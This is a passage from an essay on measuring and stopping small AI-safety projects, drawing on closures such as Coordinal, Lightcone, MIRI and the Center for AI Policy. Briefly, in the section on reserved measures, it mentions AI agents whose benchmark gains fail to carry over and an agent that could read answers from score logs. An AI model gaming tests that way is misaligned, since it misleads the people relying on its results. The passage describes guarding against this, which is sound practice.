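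Elverlin closed the business after 18 months. The client had chosen a competing internal project, and Microsoft was preparing a similar product. The team had also hoped to study a failure of strategic reasoning in GPT-3, but experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the failure mostly reflected the older model's limited ability. That finding could have justified closing the project even if the client had stayed.

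Coordinal Research, which wound down in 2026, was building a platform to automate safety research. Its founder learned that AI companies and the makers of agent software were building similar tools faster. In a final push, the founder raised the platform's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. Newer models soon matched or beat that result. The founder was burned out by then and decided to continue only with funding. Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. The founder regrets not setting sharper milestones and thinks the benchmark work should have come six to ten months earlier.

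Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, closed its heavily used Berkeley offices for people working on existential risk and related causes. The offices cost about $1.4 million a year, including staff time, and about 500 to 600 people used them from August 2021. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka had assumed that the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow was good. He had doubted this for a while, and doubted it much more after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. By January 2023 he thought the offices were too likely to be doing harm to justify the effort.

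Habryka could not have settled that question by attracting more visitors. He relied on a broad judgement about the community, which he suspected came partly from feeling alienated as the field became more professional. A colleague interviewed 16 people who worked in the offices and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. The decision may have been wrong, but Habryka had at least identified the assumption that the offices' value depended on.

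Leaders' judgement also changed the course of MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety groups (MIRI, 2024). In 2020 it said that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because its two senior figures no longer had enough hope in it. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, after politicians and the public proved more receptive than it expected. For example, a *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. This interest was evidence of adoption, but MIRI still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than the other plans it knew of. A staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium to long term.

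A team can also come close to its target and still change course. *Incubating AI x-risk projects* describes an incubation team that aimed to launch one promising project by the end of October but expected to do so by early January. The team estimated that five full-time staff could launch about two projects a year. It no longer incubated projects by default and began to consider running them itself.

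We can learn little from other closures about whether the projects worked. Arkose held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals about moving into AI safety, then closed because it couldn't raise money. Funders gave it very little feedback, and often none. The Center for AI Policy held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and also ran out of money. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* says "we don't really know" what impact the group had. The best evidence it offers is that three congressional offices accepted the group's changes to draft bills. It blames the closure on hiring mistakes and a very high bar for funding advocacy, but it was written by a former employee, who is not a neutral judge of how much each mattered.

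A funder's refusal can reflect a careful private judgement that a project doesn't work, but founders who never hear the reasons can't learn from it. They still have to stop when the money runs out, but they shouldn't tell the next team that the idea failed.

### Bad idea or bad execution?

When a stop rule triggers, the founder still has to decide whether to drop the idea or try it again properly. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a clear case of poor execution. Nearly 300 people signed up for up to five weeks of work on what the organiser considered the hard part of alignment, but only about 15 took part. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else could write it. A teammate's custom reviewing software took days to fix, and the programme started two weeks late. These problems don't show whether such a programme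 could make progress on alignment.

To tell whether a project's idea or its execution failed, a founder can look only at the people who received what the project was meant to give them. If a course reached 15 people instead of 300 but most of those 15 went on to useful work, its recruitment or organisation failed. If 300 people took a well-run course and hardly any of them changed what they did, the idea is more likely to be the problem.

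A founder can also remove most of the execution problem by doing the work by hand. A commenter suggested that Elverlin could have handled his client's business processes himself before building the software. Elverlin replied that the client would probably have accepted slower service for the first few months. He added that he might then have failed faster, which he considered highly desirable.

Coordinal had both kinds of trouble. A friend who tried the app in February 2026 found the interface too confusing to use. Better design might have fixed that, but the app would have faced the same competition from AI companies, so the project would probably still not have had much counterfactual impact.

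Refine's organiser took the questions in a sensible order. He first listed what he could have done better: he had advertised in places that attracted similar people, selected too loosely for independence, and spent too little time on exercises that build a detailed understanding of alignment. He then asked whether producing new researchers was the right target even with these problems fixed, and concluded that it probably wasn't the most important one for him.

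Founders can always blame a failure on execution, so a stop rule should limit retries. One retry seems reasonable if the founder can name the fault, has fixed it, and writes down what should happen this time. However, a commenter on MIRI's change of course fairly pointed out that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them thought alike, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved in time. That is a good reason for someone else to try a different approach, but a weaker reason for the same team to continue with the old one.

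### Guarding against your own targets

Goodhart's law also applies to founders who set their own targets, and they have no boss to notice when a measure no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Four protections are practical for a small team, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is to report every count alongside a measure of effect. Arkose, for example, asked people after a call whether it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, and 78% of those who gave feedback said yes. Only 52% gave feedback, so the confirmed share is about 41% of everyone it called. They also answered straight after the call, before they had done anything, so a follow-up six months later would be more informative. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation with several measures than with one, but they didn't test whether adding a measure of effect corrects a misleading count.

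An outsider should judge the project's effect. One friend who tried Coordinal's app exposed a problem that its founder had missed during months of building. Judging effect is harder than judging an interface. Several alignment researchers told Refine's organiser that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. But some participants had already worked in the field, so a blind before-and-after test would have been more informative.

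Founders should also ask critics for the strongest case that the project does harm. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* reports that nobody who discussed the article with its writer thought the group had done more harm than good. This is reassuring only if the writer asked people who were likely to think it had. Some funders worry that advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue, and one of them could have written a stronger case against the group than a friend could. A founder can ask someone who declined to fund the project for a one-page case against it, then track one of the harms it describes. There seems to be no good study of whether this changes founders' decisions, but it takes little time, and Karnofsky's doubts about whether safety work does more good than harm suggest that there is usually a case to be made.

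Finally, at least one measure should stay out of staff targets. The best evidence is that Chen and colleagues needed held-back tests to tell when their AI agents' gains failed to carry over. Coordinal's founder similarly cleaned the score logs so that the platform's AI agent couldn't work out the right answers from them. Human staff need the same precaution, and since surrogation doesn't seem to depend on pay, the team also shouldn't discuss the reserved measure every week.

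### The case for measuring less

Some of the most important philanthropic successes looked unpromising for years. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* cites the research behind the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill as examples. It treats a grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, said it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. In the current, milder version, Coefficient Giving expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good.

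Stop rules can still be valuable when most projects fail, because stopping early gives the team another chance at a hit. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 1, and the team could replace it with another bet of the same kind. A check that takes 5% of the team's time, detects half of the failures and wrongly stops 10% of the hits raises the expected value to about 1.31.

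The check does more harm than good if it wrongly stops more than about 44% of future hits. It may easily stop that many of the unusual ones after six months, particularly if the judge prefers familiar ideas. Coefficient Giving's funding for gene drives, a genetic method of fighting malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved any lives. A stop rule based on lives saved would already have ended that work, whereas one based on scientific progress would not. The stop rule for an ambitious project should therefore be based on an early step that a future hit would have to pass.

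Hits-based funders and advocates of measurement agree on most practical points. Coefficient Giving doesn't require strong evidence in advance, but it tries to fund only projects with clear goals and visible outputs, and won't fund one if it isn't sure what success would look like. It also considers the worst plausible outcome and tracks its own forecasts. The two groups disagree about how much early disappointment to tolerate before stopping a project. A funder with hundreds of grants can absorb many failures, while a founder has only one project at a time. This may make founders too quick to abandon a long shot or too reluctant to admit that it has failed.

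A stronger argument against measurement is that measurable work crowds out better work. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* argues that funders favour immediate, concrete outputs over advocacy, whose effects are slow and diffuse, and estimates that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety funding. That preference could explain the low share, but so could the fear that bad advocacy will backfire. Funders who ask for numbers may also get made-up ones. Coordinal's founder thought estimates in basis points of existential risk were meaningless and wrote that "ego stopped me from making up the numbers anyway", but that making them up would probably have been wiser.

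Karnofsky's advice to choose among competitive options by personal fit limits how much measuring makes sense before a project starts. In the first example, a team that is 20% more productive on work that suits it raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.84, about three times the gain from the check. Coordinal went through two co-founder splits and ended in burnout, which suggests that fit can decide whether a project survives. But fit only multiplies a project's effect, so a useless project stays useless however well it suits the team. A founder should therefore follow a check over fit when the check can reliably separate the options, but otherwise another month of comparing them is mostly wasted.

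### One page for a three-person project

Suppose the team behind the evaluation tool with 5,000 users has three people. If it spends 5% of its time on measurement, it has about six hours a week between them. Its sheet could look like this:

| | What the team tracks | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Frontier developers that have run the tool on their own models this quarter | The team, every month |
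| Measure of effect | Serious problems the tool found that were missing from the list the developer wrote beforehand | An outside researcher, every quarter |
| Sign of harm | Releases a developer brought forward because the tool found nothing | A critic of the project, who interviews release staff twice a year |
| Weakest assumption | Developers change decisions because of an outside test (estimated chance: 20%) | The team, by asking former release staff this month |
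| Stop rule | Stop if no frontier developer has run the tool by the end of January 2027, or if none can name a decision it changed by the end of December 2027. Allow one six-month extension, only for a fault in execution that the outside researcher agrees the team has fixed | The outside researcher, who keeps a dated copy |

The 5,000 users don't appear on the sheet, because the theory of change doesn't depend on them. The team can still count them if the number helps find bugs or recruit staff.

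The team also needs a measure that nobody is using as a target. The outside researcher can keep a few models with planted faults and run the tool on them twice a year. If the tool finds more faults over time in the team's test models but not in the researcher's, the team has probably been tuning the tool to its own tests.
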